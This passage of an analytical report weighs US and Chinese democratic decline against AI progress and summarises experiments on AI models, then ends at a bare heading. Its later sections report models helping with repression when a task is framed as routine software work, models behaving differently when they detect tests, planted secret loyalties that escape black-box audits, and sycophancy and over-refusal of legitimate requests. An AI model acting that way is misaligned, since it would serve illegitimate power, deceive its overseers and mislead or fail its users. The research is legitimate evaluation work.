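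Bright Line Watch, a group of American political scientists, regularly asks several hundred colleagues to rate American democracy from 0 to 100. The average rating fell from 67 after the November 2024 election to 55 in February 2025, a few weeks into Trump's second term. This is closer to V-Dem's result than to Freedom House's, but Bright Line Watch and V-Dem are not independent, since both rely largely on academics who read the same news and research. The speed of the fall suggests that some respondents were rating what they expected to happen. Bright Line Watch's regular surveys do not cover China.

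The Polity Project, which scores countries from -10 to +10, judged the United States most harshly. It lowered the country's score from +10 in 2015 to +5 in 2020, below its threshold for a democracy. In January 2025, before most of the events behind the fall in the country's V-Dem score, Polity placed the United States "at the cusp of autocracy". Pew Research Center leaves Polity out of its charts because the project no longer has steady funding or updates its scores every year.

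### Whether gloomy experts could have caused the fall

V-Dem's model corrects for experts who are always strict, but it assumes that their standards stay the same over time. Little and Meng doubt this. They suspect that growing news coverage of democratic decline has led experts who read it to see decline in their own countries. To avoid relying on such judgements, they looked at facts that any informed person would record the same way. Worldwide, ruling parties lost elections about as often as they had since the late 1990s, and leaders did not evade term limits more often. More journalists were in jail, but fewer were killed.

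They accept that democracy has declined in some countries, such as Hungary and Venezuela, and that leaders may be weakening it in ways their indicators would miss. They argue that anyone who claims a global decline should provide better evidence.

Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues (2025), in *Global Trends and Expert Perceptions*, surveyed 334 V-Dem experts to test whether pessimism about democracy worldwide makes experts more pessimistic about their own countries. Some 88% thought democracy had declined worldwide over the previous decade. About half of the experts, chosen at random, answered a question about the global trend before questions about their own country. On a scale from 0 (substantial decline) to 1 (substantial increase), this group rated the trend in their country's democracy at 0.31, and the others rated it at 0.35, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

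The researchers also asked experts to rate the trend in their country's restaurants. Those who had first thought about the state of democracy worldwide rated it at 0.63 instead of 0.71, a statistically significant difference. Marquardt and colleagues are too generous in concluding that experts can keep their general mood out of their own subject. The estimate for democracy is in the direction Little and Meng predict, and its margin of error includes an effect as large as the one on restaurants. The researchers' comparison with the experts' actual V-Dem ratings is more reassuring, since it suggests that replacing the mostly pessimistic experts with equally optimistic ones would change the ratings by only about 3% of the scale.

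In *Measuring Backsliding with Observables*, Weitzel, Gerring and colleagues try to combine the two approaches by linking observable facts to experts' scores. This makes the scores less dependent on any expert's current mood, but it works only for changes that show up in the facts someone has chosen to record.

Raters' pessimism about democracy worldwide is a poor explanation for the fall in the US score in 2025. It should have lowered scores in many countries, but the world average fell only from 0.374 to 0.372, and 175 of 179 countries showed no statistically significant change. If raters' standards were gradually shifting with news coverage, that would also be unlikely to produce such a large fall in a single year.

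Bias against one president is harder to rule out. American political scientists are mostly on the left, and the experiment did not test what they think of Trump. Nord and colleagues call the unitary executive theory a "fringe constitutional doctrine", but three months after their report appeared, the Supreme Court adopted a large part of the theory in Trump v. Slaughter. An expert who thinks a dismissal is illegal will probably rate the president's respect for the constitution lower than one who agrees with the Court.

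Ordinary party politics may also explain some of the fall in legislative constraints, since members of Congress seldom investigate a president of their own party. But Republicans also controlled the White House and both houses of Congress in 2017, when the American score fell by 0.08, less than half as much as in 2025. Even if bias accounted for half of the 2025 fall, the rest would be slightly larger than the fall in 2017.

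American democracy has not weakened by Little and Meng's main test, since the party in power lost the 2024 presidential election and gave up the White House, and the president's party lost the November 2026 midterms. This is consistent with V-Dem, whose ratings of American elections did not fall in 2025 either. The decline V-Dem found was in checks on the president and in freedom of expression, which Little and Meng agree are harder to measure objectively.

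Some facts about those checks require little judgement. In 2025 Trump signed 225 executive orders while Congress passed 49 laws, most of them minor, and he dismissed the inspectors general of at least 17 agencies. These facts support V-Dem's view that power moved towards the president, but they don't settle whether the score should have fallen by 0.18 or 0.09, because someone has to judge how much dismissing an inspector general matters.

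V-Dem's next annual ratings will be the first to take the 2026 midterms into account. A poor rating for those elections would lower the American score further. The score for legislative constraints could recover once Democrats take control in January 2027, if they use their power to investigate the president.

### Why a rating is not the value of a future

The ratings could be used to adjust the earlier calculation about racing, in which a gap of 40 points justified an added risk of catastrophe of up to 11.1%. Reducing the gap by a quarter, which V-Dem's figures might support, lowers that limit to 9.4%. Reducing it by 4%, in line with Freedom House's ratings, lowers the limit only to 10.9%.

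But there is no reason to assume that differences in score are proportional to differences in value. A drop of 0.18 might matter little if the government still leaves office when it loses an election, and enormously if it no longer does. The ratings also leave out how governments treat people abroad. The 2003 invasion of Iraq barely affected the American score.

The index also can't register much further decline in China, whose score is already only 0.04. If AI let both governments watch everyone and replace every disobedient official, the American score might drop by 0.5, and the gap between the two countries would nearly disappear even if life in China also became much worse. The smaller gap may accurately reflect the loss of political checks but badly understate the added suffering in China, since a dictatorship that scores 0.04 can still imprison many more people.

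A high score is also weak evidence that institutions will keep working. The experts gave legislative constraints in the United States 0.86 in 2024 and 0.61 a year later. Congress still had nearly all its legal powers, but its members had mostly stopped using them. The 2024 score described how members were behaving at the time and did not predict how they would behave under a different president. It is even less useful for predicting how a government would behave once AI has largely replaced its staff.

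## Whether American institutions have corrected abuses of power

Weakened checks on power can recover. Congress or the agencies eventually stopped most of the surveillance abuses. Defenders of an American lead expect the country to correct other abuses too, because courts strike down illegal orders, Congress and the states resist, journalists expose wrongdoing, and voters remove the people responsible. If they are right, an American-led transition might go badly for a while and then recover.

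### How often democracies fail and recover

Rich democracies have hardly ever failed. *Modernization* (Przeworski and Limongi, 1997) covers 135 countries from about 1950 to 1990. Democracies with an income per head below $1,000, in 1985 prices, broke down in 9 of 72 country-years, or 12.5%. Those above $7,000 had no breakdowns in 619 country-years. The richest democracy to fail was Argentina in 1976, at $6,055.

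*Democratic Resilience in the United States* (Kaufman, 2025) puts the income threshold at $35,966 in 2025 dollars, compared with an American income of $89,678. That conversion treats the original figure as 1975 dollars. If the figure is in 1985 dollars, the threshold is only about $18,000, and at least one democracy has since failed above that level. Treisman records Hungary's breakdown in 2018 at an income of about $26,000, when the United States was still more than twice as rich.

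Treisman also estimated the yearly risk that American democracy would fall below each index's threshold. The table adds an estimate by Przeworski and keeps the yearly risk constant over ten years.

| Estimate for the United States | Risk in one year | Risk over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Przeworski, from income and past changes of party | 1 in 1.8 million | 0.0006% |
| Treisman, Polity threshold | 0.04% | 0.4% |
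| Treisman, V-Dem threshold | 0.07% | 0.7% |
| Treisman, Freedom House "free" status | 0.6% | 5.8% |

Przeworski's number is far more precise than the data allow. Even if the true risk were 0.5% a year, the chance of seeing no failures in 619 country-years would be about 5%. Three weeks into Trump's second term, Przeworski himself wrote in *Two days in Adam Przeworski's Diary* (2025) that neither his theory nor his statistics helped him understand what was happening. Treisman's models also estimated a very low risk that the United States would lose V-Dem's stricter status of liberal democracy, but V-Dem recorded that loss for 2025.

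The outlook is much worse for a democracy that has already begun to decline. In a January 2025 policy brief for V-Dem, Nord and Lindberg counted 99 episodes of decline between 1900 and 2023. Democracy broke down in roughly 80% of them and returned after a breakdown in 46%, on average within five years of the start of the decline. No country whose decline lasted more than a decade regained its earlier level of democracy, with the possible exception of Bolivia.

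These statistics differ from Treisman's because they cover a different group of countries. Treisman estimates how often democracy fails in countries like the United States, and V-Dem estimates how often it fails in countries where it is already declining. The United States now belongs to both groups, and hardly any other country ever has. By Polity's count, 73% of breakdowns happened in countries that had been democratic for less than 20 years and had incomes below $10,000, so 80% is probably far too high for the United States. Treisman's 0.07% is probably too low, because it doesn't account for the events of 2025.

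Researchers also disagree about how completely democracies recover. *When Autocratization is Reversed* (Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues, 2024) found that 93% of turnarounds restored or improved the earlier level of democracy. Kaufman finds that few, if any, recent backsliders have regained their earlier level. Part of the difference is that 54 of the 98 turnarounds began in countries that were already autocracies, where the earlier level was easier to regain.

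### The tariff ruling and obedience to lower courts

Nord and Lindberg report that in most recent recoveries, courts and elections worked in varying combinations with resistance from parties, civil society, the media and the public. Acting early, they add, seems to have been critical. American courts passed an important test over tariffs. From February 2025 Trump taxed imports from most of the world under a 1977 law on economic emergencies that does not mention tariffs. On 20 February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled six to three that the law did not give him the power to impose them. Two of the three justices he had appointed were in the majority.

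The government stopped collecting the tariffs within days of the ruling. Trump announced a new 10% tariff on the day of the ruling, but he had to use a 1974 trade law that caps such tariffs at 15% and lets them run for only 150 days unless Congress extends them. The ruling therefore limited his power to impose tariffs, which he had treated as unlimited. But it came almost nine months after a trade court found the emergency tariffs unlawful in May 2025, and the government kept collecting them while it appealed.

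Lower-court judges have found the administration harder to control. In July 2025 the Washington Post examined 165 lawsuits in which judges had ruled against the administration, and found that in 57 of them the administration was accused of defying or frustrating the court. In January 2026 Minnesota's chief federal judge, Patrick Schiltz, listed 96 orders that Immigration and Customs Enforcement had violated in 74 cases. Lower courts also lost one of their strongest tools in June 2025, when the Supreme Court ruled that district judges may not block a policy nationwide to protect individual plaintiffs, though class actions can still achieve some of the same results.

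The administration has usually delayed and argued over the meaning of court orders without openly refusing to obey them. Kilmar Abrego Garcia's case is an example. In March 2025 the government deported him to El Salvador, although an immigration judge had forbidden it. The Supreme Court told the government on 10 April to facilitate his return, and he came back 57 days later to face new criminal charges. Delay is much better than open defiance, but the effect may be the same for someone in a foreign prison.

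### Congress and the midterm elections

Congress did little about the tariffs. The Senate voted in October 2025 to end several of them, and the House voted 219 to 211 in February 2026 to end those on Canada, but these votes had no legal effect. A 1976 law originally let a simple majority of each chamber end a national emergency without the president's consent, but a 1983 Supreme Court decision made that procedure invalid. Congress now has to pass a measure that the president can veto.

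In the November 2026 elections, Democrats took control of both chambers of Congress, with majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). AP's *Democrats win the US House and Senate* reports that about half of voters called government corruption crucial to their choice, and about half said the same of the cost of living.

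Trump had tried to improve his party's chances. Republicans redrew districts in Texas and Florida, hoping to gain as many as nine seats, but failed. His administration sued in Alaska to block certification of the Senate result if the Republican lost, on the ground that another candidate had the same name. But he also said he would accept the national results. States and counties run American elections, so a president cannot change the count through any single office.

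From January 2027 Democrats can issue subpoenas and refuse to pass spending bills. The president keeps his executive powers and his veto (National Law Review, *2026 Midterm Election*, 2026). If every member votes, overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so Democrats would need about 31 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators. They would also need about 11 Republican senators to remove him after an impeachment.

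Investigations can also take years. In April 2019 a House committee subpoenaed Don McGahn, Trump's former White House counsel. He testified in June 2021, after Trump had left office.

Nord and Lindberg conclude that legislatures can do very little to stop a decline once it has started. South Korea's parliament was an exception in December 2024, when it voted down a declaration of martial law less than three hours after the president announced it. The legislators were quick and brave, but they also relied on the restraint of the soldiers he had sent to the building, who did not use enough force to prevent the vote.

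Newspapers can act faster than congressional committees. Lau and colleagues describe the case of Megaspeed, a Singapore company accused of helping to supply restricted Nvidia chips to China. Commerce Department agents had investigated it for months before the case passed to the Justice Department in late 2025. The New York Times published new revelations on 29 October 2026, and the Commerce Department put Megaspeed on its export blacklist 25 days later.

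### State AI laws and the attempts to override them

States have written most of the binding American rules on AI. California's frontier AI law, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, report serious safety incidents, and summarize for the state the risks from models they use only internally. The last requirement addresses the danger that a company might quietly keep its best system for itself. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires safety plans and incident reports. Since January 2026, Illinois has barred employers from using AI in ways that discriminate.

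The technology industry wants a single national AI standard. *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) cites the group's count of 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. In *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026), CCIA's head points to state laws that require companies to check users' ages while restricting the information they could use to do it. He is right that such conflicts cost small firms the most. Federal attempts to override state laws, however, have gone much further than removing these conflicts.

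| Date | Federal attempt | Result by 1 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | A ten-year ban on state AI laws, in a budget bill | The Senate removed it, 99 to 1 |
| December 2025 | An executive order to sue states over AI laws and withhold some broadband money | No court ruling; Colorado weakened its law |
| March 2026 | A White House plan for a "minimally burdensome" national standard | Congress has not passed it |
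| July 2026 | A Federal Trade Commission statement that federal rules override some state laws | Still a proposal |
| July 2026 | The FRONTIER Act, which would bar new state duties in three areas | A sponsor is rewriting it to protect stricter state laws |

Colorado is the administration's clearest success. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the state replaced its 2024 AI law before any court had ruled on lawsuits by the Justice Department and Musk's xAI. Colorado's governor had doubts about the old law from the start, so the lawsuits were probably only part of the reason. But the federal government can sometimes get a state to change its law by making it expect a long lawsuit, without having to win in court.

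The FRONTIER Act grew out of a bipartisan draft. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft would have overridden state laws for three years. Democrat Lori Trahan now wants a federal minimum that states may exceed. Her Republican co-author has not agreed to the change, and Trump could veto it. If Congress and the president cannot agree, the state laws stay in force. Opposition to a broad override also comes from both parties. PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework* reports that governors called in November for a national framework that preserves state authority.

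State AI laws, however, mainly check companies and do little to constrain the president. Because federal law is supreme, a state cannot regulate how the Pentagon or the immigration authorities use AI. Even if California learned that a company had built a dangerous system, the state would have no say in what the federal government did with it.

### How long correction has taken

METR, a research group that tests AI systems, measures a model's capability by how long a skilled person would take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. Its *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, estimated that this task length had doubled every 89 days since 2024. Later estimates of the doubling time by the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic are closer to four months. The table uses four months to show how far capability would advance during a correction that took as long as each of five American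 ones.

| Abuse | Began | What ended it | Months | Doublings of AI capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal of Japanese Americans from the West Coast | February 1942 | The army lifted the ban, December 1944 | 34 | 8.5 |
| Senator McCarthy's accusations | February 1950 | The Senate censured him, December 1954 | 58 | 14.5 |
| Watergate | June 1972 | Nixon resigned, August 1974 | 26 | 6.5 |
| Emergency tariffs | February 2025 | Supreme Court ruling, February 2026 | 12.5 | 3.1 |
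| Deportation of Abrego Garcia | March 2025 | He returned, June 2025 | 2.7 | 0.7 |

During a delay as long as the one over tariffs, AI would become able to handle tasks about nine times as long (2^3.1), or about 19 times as long at METR's faster rate. After a delay as long as Watergate, the tasks would be about 90 times as long. The figure for McCarthy can't be taken literally, because it assumes that the trend continues for almost five years, and METR says its tests are already unreliable above 16 hours. Task length is also not a direct measure of power. But the comparison supports Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, who told the panel Keith describes that the FRONTIER Act's override was too long because "three years is a lifetime in AI"; task length would double nine times in that period.

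The dates depend on what counts as the abuse. McCarthyism began before McCarthy's involvement, with a 1947 programme to test federal employees' loyalty, and people who had lost their jobs did not get them back when the Senate censured him. The recent cases are quicker partly because they are narrower. A court could settle the tariff dispute by interpreting one law, but no single ruling could have ended McCarthyism.

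The table also leaves out abuses that lasted much longer. Mississippi adopted a constitution in 1890 that kept nearly all the state's Black citizens from voting, and Congress did not effectively stop this until the Voting Rights Act of 1965. American courts, elections and newspapers operated throughout those 75 years but did not correct the abuse, partly because its victims could not vote.

Elections sometimes also delay correction. By the spring of 1944 senior officials no longer saw a military reason to keep Japanese Americans out of the West Coast states, but President Roosevelt waited until after his re-election in November to let them return. In December the Supreme Court upheld the original exclusion in Korematsu v. United States, but ruled on the same day that the government could not detain citizens whose loyalty it accepted.

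### When slow correction is enough

A late correction works well when the harm is reversible. Importers paid more than $130 billion in emergency tariffs, and the government can return that money to them, though not to the shoppers who paid higher prices. During World War II, the government imprisoned about 120,000 people of Japanese descent in camps, and many of them lost farms and businesses. In 1988 Congress apologized and granted each survivor $20,000, which repaired only a small part of the damage. The country could still apologize because nobody had used the camps to take control of Congress or the courts.

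Correction fails if an abuse disables the people who would correct it before they act. Suppose that institutions take C months on average to stop an abuse and that the leader needs L months on average to make his power irreversible. If both happen at random with constant chances, and neither affects the other, the institutions act first with probability

L / (L + C).

If C is 24 months, about as long as Watergate took, and L is 120 months, matching the decade after which V-Dem finds almost no recoveries, the institutions win 83% of the time. If AI cut L to 12 months, they would win only 33% of the time, and they would have to act in about two and a half months on average to get back to 83%. These numbers are illustrative, but they show why a good record against slow opponents is weak evidence that the institutions would stop a fast one.

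AI could shorten C as well. Journalists and congressional staff could use it to search millions of documents, and judges can already suspend a policy within days. Election dates are harder to change. Voters got their first nationwide chance to respond to Trump's second term after 21 months, and the new Congress takes office two months later. An 18-month transition might include no congressional elections, while a ten-year transition would include five.

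In 2025 and 2026, the president lost in the Supreme Court and at the polls, and both times he gave way on the main point. These events support the claim that American institutions can correct abuses of power during a transition that lasts several election cycles. They are much weaker evidence about a leader who has an AI workforce and no longer needs judges or legislators to cooperate.

### How China has reversed course

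China's one-party state has also abandoned disastrous policies, sometimes very quickly. In late November 2022, people in many cities protested against the zero-Covid policy after a fire killed ten people in an apartment block in Ürümqi. On 7 December the government suddenly dropped most of the restrictions, before many old people had had enough doses of vaccine. Xiao and colleagues estimated in *JAMA Network Open* in 2023 that about 1.87 million more adults than expected died in the next two months.

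Nobody could vote the leadership out for that, or for keeping the policy so long. The economy and the spread of more infectious variants had made it very costly months earlier. The protests probably hastened the decision, but police used phone data to trace some participants, and better AI surveillance could stop such protests before they grow.

China's greatest correction came after 1978, when Deng Xiaoping and his allies dismantled collective farming and opened the economy. Incomes rose enormously. But the reformers could act only because Mao had died in 1976. Defence Minister Peng Dehuai had criticized Mao's Great Leap Forward in 1959, during the famine it caused. Mao dismissed him and continued the policy, and the famine killed around 30 million people.

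Chinese leaders thus correct policies when they or their successors want to, while Americans can also remove theirs. This is a large advantage for the United States as long as elections still decide who governs. Deng's generation tried to give China something similar by limiting the president to two terms in the 1982 constitution. In 2018 the National People's Congress voted 2,958 to two to abolish the limit, which allowed Xi Jinping to remain president.

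## Experiments on whose orders AI models follow

If AI replaced the soldiers and officials who might refuse an unlawful order, the AI itself could still refuse. Researchers have tested current models by asking them to help with repression, power grabs and war crimes. They mostly test the versions sold to the public, so the results show how models respond to ordinary customers but reveal much less about how they would respond to a president or chief executive who can have a model changed.

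### Requests to seize power

In *The Dictatorship Eval* (March 2026), the political scientist Andrew Hall tested five models on 138 scenarios based on the methods of past authoritarian governments. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 resisted every direct request, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted most. xAI's Grok 4 complied with half of them, and the Chinese model DeepSeek V3.2 complied with nearly 80%. Other AI models graded the answers, and Hall had not yet checked their grades against human ones.

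In *PowerBench*, Martorell, Brau and colleagues (2026) tested 12 American and 12 Chinese models on 576 requests. The models refused 3.1% of requests in which the user would gain power without taking it from anyone, and 23.6% of those in which the user would take it from someone else. They refused 13.8% of requests to take power from one person and 41.3% of requests to take it from a whole society.

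The models were not necessarily wrong to help with the rest, since the requests mention no illegal means and some concern ordinary rivalry at work or in business. Average refusal rates ranged from about 1% to 35% across the 24 models. This variation is more worrying, because someone who can choose among the models can use the most permissive one.

The two tests had different results for Chinese models. DeepSeek was the most compliant model in Hall's test, but in PowerBench, Martorell and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the two countries' models, and estimated that the Chinese ones refused more often. PowerBench is the better guide to the countries because it covers 12 models from each, though Hall's requests are closer to what a would-be dictator would ask for.

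Models also do well when an order is flagrantly illegal. Hernandez Delgado describes a 2025 experiment by the Luxembourg Tech School, which gave eight models 322 requests to violate the laws of war, for instance by targeting civilians. Most of the models refused more than 90% of the requests. Disputed orders, like the one that sent the National Guard to Los Angeles, would be a harder test.

### How wording and authority change the answer

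The models Hall tested complied somewhat more often when he used euphemisms. When he presented the task as a routine change to software, all five complied almost every time, even though the software's repressive purpose was obvious. GPT-5.4, for example, fixed a bug in a database of citizens' social credit scores without questioning the database's purpose. Routine software requests are probably a more realistic test than open requests for help with a dictatorship, because large organizations divide their work into small technical tasks. DOGE used ChatGPT for one such task, labeling humanities grants.

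*HireWatch* (2026) tested whether AI models would choose job interview questions that break American employment law. They did so more often when the instruction had an official-sounding reason (company policy or insurance) than when it was presented as one person's wish. If this holds for more serious offences, models might be more likely to follow a president's unlawful order once an agency had turned it into a policy.

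Telling the models to comply with the law substantially reduced violations in *HireWatch*, but did not eliminate them. Adding the full text of the law did not reduce violations further, which suggests that the models already knew it. This is modestly encouraging for law-following AI, but whoever writes the models' instructions can omit the instruction to comply with the law.

Models can also help an illegitimate ruler by refusing requests. In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) asked models to help people evade rules that were unjust or absurd, came from an illegitimate authority, or allowed a justified exception. The models refused 75.4% of these requests, often after discussing what was wrong with the rule. A model that behaves this way might refuse to help someone seize power illegally, but also refuse to help citizens evade that person's decrees afterward.

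### The companies' rules on illegitimate power

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, sets out the values the company tries to train into the model. It says Claude should refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks, just as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. To judge legitimacy, Claude should consider whether someone is gaining power by a fair process, remains answerable to courts and the press, and acts openly. OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, says its models should not erode people's participation in civic life.

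The constitution covers only Anthropic's mainline, general-access models and says that some specialized models do not fully fit it, so it gives no assurance about the Pentagon's Claude Gov. It is also unclear how much OpenAI's rules shape the models it supplies to the Pentagon. A president would be most likely to use these versions.

Anthropic checks its public models against its own rules. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes about 3,200 simulated sessions, which the company scored for misuse including help with coups, election tampering and political surveillance. It also measured whether the model accepted claims of authority that it could not verify. Anthropic concluded that Opus 5 cooperated with misuse less than any other model it tested. However, Anthropic's own models conducted and graded the sessions. In its *System Card* (2026) for the earlier Opus 4.8, Anthropic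 acknowledges that the model occasionally complied with extreme requests, and that its willingness to help with sensitive ones could depend on which country it thought was involved.

Hall writes in his newsletter, Free Systems, that Anthropic now uses his test to train its models as well as evaluate them. In its system cards, Anthropic says only that his test inspired one of its measures. If Hall is right, a good score on his published scenarios may partly reflect practice.

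Models can also often tell that they are being tested. When the UK AI Security Institute asked Opus 5 to compare records of real use with imitations, it picked the real ones 95% of the time. Anthropic found that suppressing this awareness in Opus 4.6 made the model modestly more cooperative with misuse, as Mowshowitz discusses in *Claude Opus 4.6*. Models may therefore refuse somewhat less often in real use than in tests.

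### Whether auditors can find hidden loyalties

A model with a secret loyalty could pass all these tests. In 2024 Anthropic researchers found that the hidden behaviour of their "sleeper agents" could survive standard safety training. The following year Anthropic asked four teams to find a hidden objective in a model. Three succeeded, but the fourth, which could only talk to the model, did not.

*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) describes test models built to favour a particular person or institution only in narrow circumstances. Auditors who could question the models, but not examine their inner workings or training data, tended to miss the loyalty. The researchers planted these loyalties, so the experiment is not evidence that any company has planted one. But it supports Forethought's proposal that outside auditors should see a model's training data and code.

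### Simulated nuclear crises

Governments may also ask AI for advice on when to use force. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three American models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both players chose an action, from surrender to all-out nuclear war, without seeing the other's choice. For each action listed, the table gives the share of each model's games in which it went at least that far.

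| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic nuclear attack | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The last column represents only three cases of all-out war, and only Gemini chose it deliberately. The other two occurred because Payne's simulation occasionally replaced an action with a more aggressive one to represent an accident. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning in one of those games and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other.

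No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions, even when it was losing. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. But the deadline games also had different scenarios, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario.

In a 2024 experiment that Payne cites, older models were more aggressive than national security experts in an imagined crisis between the United States and China. But these simulations are weak evidence of what a state would do. The models played fictional leaders in a game that somebody had to win, and nobody would die if they chose badly. A real president would have other advisers and could reject the AI's advice. A government could also train its model to recommend concessions, or change the model's instructions if it disliked the results.

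Payne did not test any Chinese models, so his results don't show which country would be more dangerous. If AI advisers did make leaders on both sides more willing to escalate, that would increase the risk of catastrophe from racing but would not change the gap between the two outcomes.

### American and Chinese models on political questions

Chinese rules require AI services to restrict content that threatens state power, national unity or social stability. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu found that Chinese models refused political questions substantially more often than models from elsewhere.

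In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave AI models requests that differed only in whether they named Chinese or foreign cities. Chinese models refused more often when the request concerned China. They were also more likely to refuse help with organizing people than with expressing an opinion, even when the people wanted to support the government. The overall difference between American and Chinese models was not statistically significant, but Liu and colleagues compared only four main models from each country.

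Models can censor an answer without refusing to give one. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) found that DeepSeek seldom refused outright, but its answers often left out material that had appeared in its reasoning, especially about civil rights and public mobilization. The amount of censorship also varies between models from the same company. *R1dacted* (2025) collected 10,030 prompts that DeepSeek's R1 model tended to censor, and found that the company's V3 model censored 13.4% of them.

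In September 2025 the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models it tested. The department has an interest in this result because it also promotes American AI exports, but the finding fits those of the academic studies.

American models have political biases. The Oversight Board's *An Export We Don’t Want* found that models refused 34% of requests for political criticism about countries that punish it, compared with 14% for freer countries. Tang reports in *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech* that Claude would write a pamphlet criticizing Trump but not one criticizing China's leader. An American lead in AI would therefore not automatically spread American freedom of speech. The Board operates independently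 but is funded by Meta, which competes with Claude's developer, Anthropic.

Models' answers depend on language as well as nationality. *Democratic or Authoritarian?* (2025), by university researchers, found that models generally preferred democratic leaders but viewed authoritarian ones more favourably when questioned in Mandarin. Models also do not consistently side with their own country. In PowerBench, both American and Chinese models were slightly more willing to help others take power from the United States than to help Americans take power from others.

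### Why a model's politics say little about its owner's plans

A model's political leaning is easy to change. *AuAu* (2026) tested 17 models from China, the European Union, Russia and the United States, and found some authoritarian tendencies in all of them. Where a model came from did not predict how strong its tendencies were. A short authoritarian system prompt (an operator's standing instructions to a model) greatly strengthened these tendencies in 15 of the 17.

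The company that runs a model can also change its behaviour. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) found that DeepSeek-R1's answers on subjects sensitive in China differed clearly from those of mostly Western models, but answers from the version hosted by Amazon's cloud service did not. Some of the censorship may still remain in downloaded models, since Liu and colleagues found greater caution about China in open-weight models too.

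Developers have even more control. Anthropic makes "helpful-only" versions of its models, which have no safeguards, and uses them in testing. The head of an AI company will always be able to get round a model's guardrails, as Hall concludes. He says the same of powerful officials, but an official would need a developer's help or an open-weight model that his own staff could retrain. American companies can still refuse to help, as Anthropic did.

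Refusals by public models offer some protection against people who cannot change the model, such as a junior officer or an employee without access to its training, but they are poor evidence of what either government would do with its own version. China's government restricts what public chatbots say because it fears organized opposition, but it could give its police a model without those restrictions. The police could then use that model to find everyone who signed a petition, even if the public version refuses to help citizens organize one.

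## Studies of commercial AI and human judgement

Most people use AI as a commercial product, and the companies that sell it have reasons to please their users. Aschenbrenner's best argument for an American lead was that a free society can correct its mistakes through debate and experiment, but this requires citizens who can recognise mistakes. If companies competing for attention and revenue shape what people believe and want, the United States could make bad choices about its future even with its elections and courts intact.

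### Why a free society might choose badly

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) give the fullest account of how this could happen. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting and shopping, and because these systems cannot run without human work and thought. The second reason is easy to overlook because it has always applied.

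Kulveit and colleagues describe culture as a competition among ideas and habits, some of which spread because they help the people who adopt them and others because they exploit human weaknesses. So far every idea has needed people to pass it on, so ideas that ruined their followers tended to disappear with them. AI that can write, recommend and discuss ideas would weaken this limit. Companies already test versions of their products against each other and keep whichever holds attention best, and AI could help them find such versions much faster, without anyone intending harm. People do learn to resist new tricks, as they did with spam, but Kulveit and colleagues fear that AI will change culture faster than people can learn.

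*Viatopia* (2026), by the philosopher William MacAskill of Forethought, explains why this would matter so much. It argues that nobody knows what an ideal society looks like, so we should aim for one that can find its way to a good future. Among other things, people in that society must be able to reflect on their values and want to do so, and better arguments must win over time. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) adds that people have done very little moral reflection so far. AI advisers could help them do far more, but many may not be interested. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* warns that false but catchy ideas could also become dominant.

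MacAskill puts the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at 5% to 10% of what it could be. That is little more than a guess, but it explains why he considers making the future good an even bigger problem than ensuring that humanity survives.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that scenarios of gradual disempowerment generally assume AI will keep improving without interruption. A long pause would give people time to adapt. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) illustrates the opposite case, in which technology advances ten times faster but people do not speed up. It would be as if everyone had been awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day throughout the last century.

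### Flattery that customers prefer

Experiments can test whether products people like can also impair their judgement, which is the first step in a forecast about whole cultures, but they cannot test the forecast itself. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, took 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had voted that all of these writers had. On average, 11 leading AI models cleared the writer in 51% of cases. When people asked for general advice, the models endorsed their actions nearly 50% more than human advisers did.

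In the main experiment, 800 people each discussed a quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot randomly set to flatter them or not. Those who got the flattering version rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale and were half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. Yet they rated its answers 9% higher, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. A company that trains its models on customer ratings, or wants customers to return, therefore has a reason to offer chatbots that flatter users.

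The experiment measured what people intended to do, not whether they apologised. It also compared two chatbots, so it cannot show that asking a chatbot is worse than asking a loyal friend, who may also flatter.

### How customer ratings changed GPT-4o

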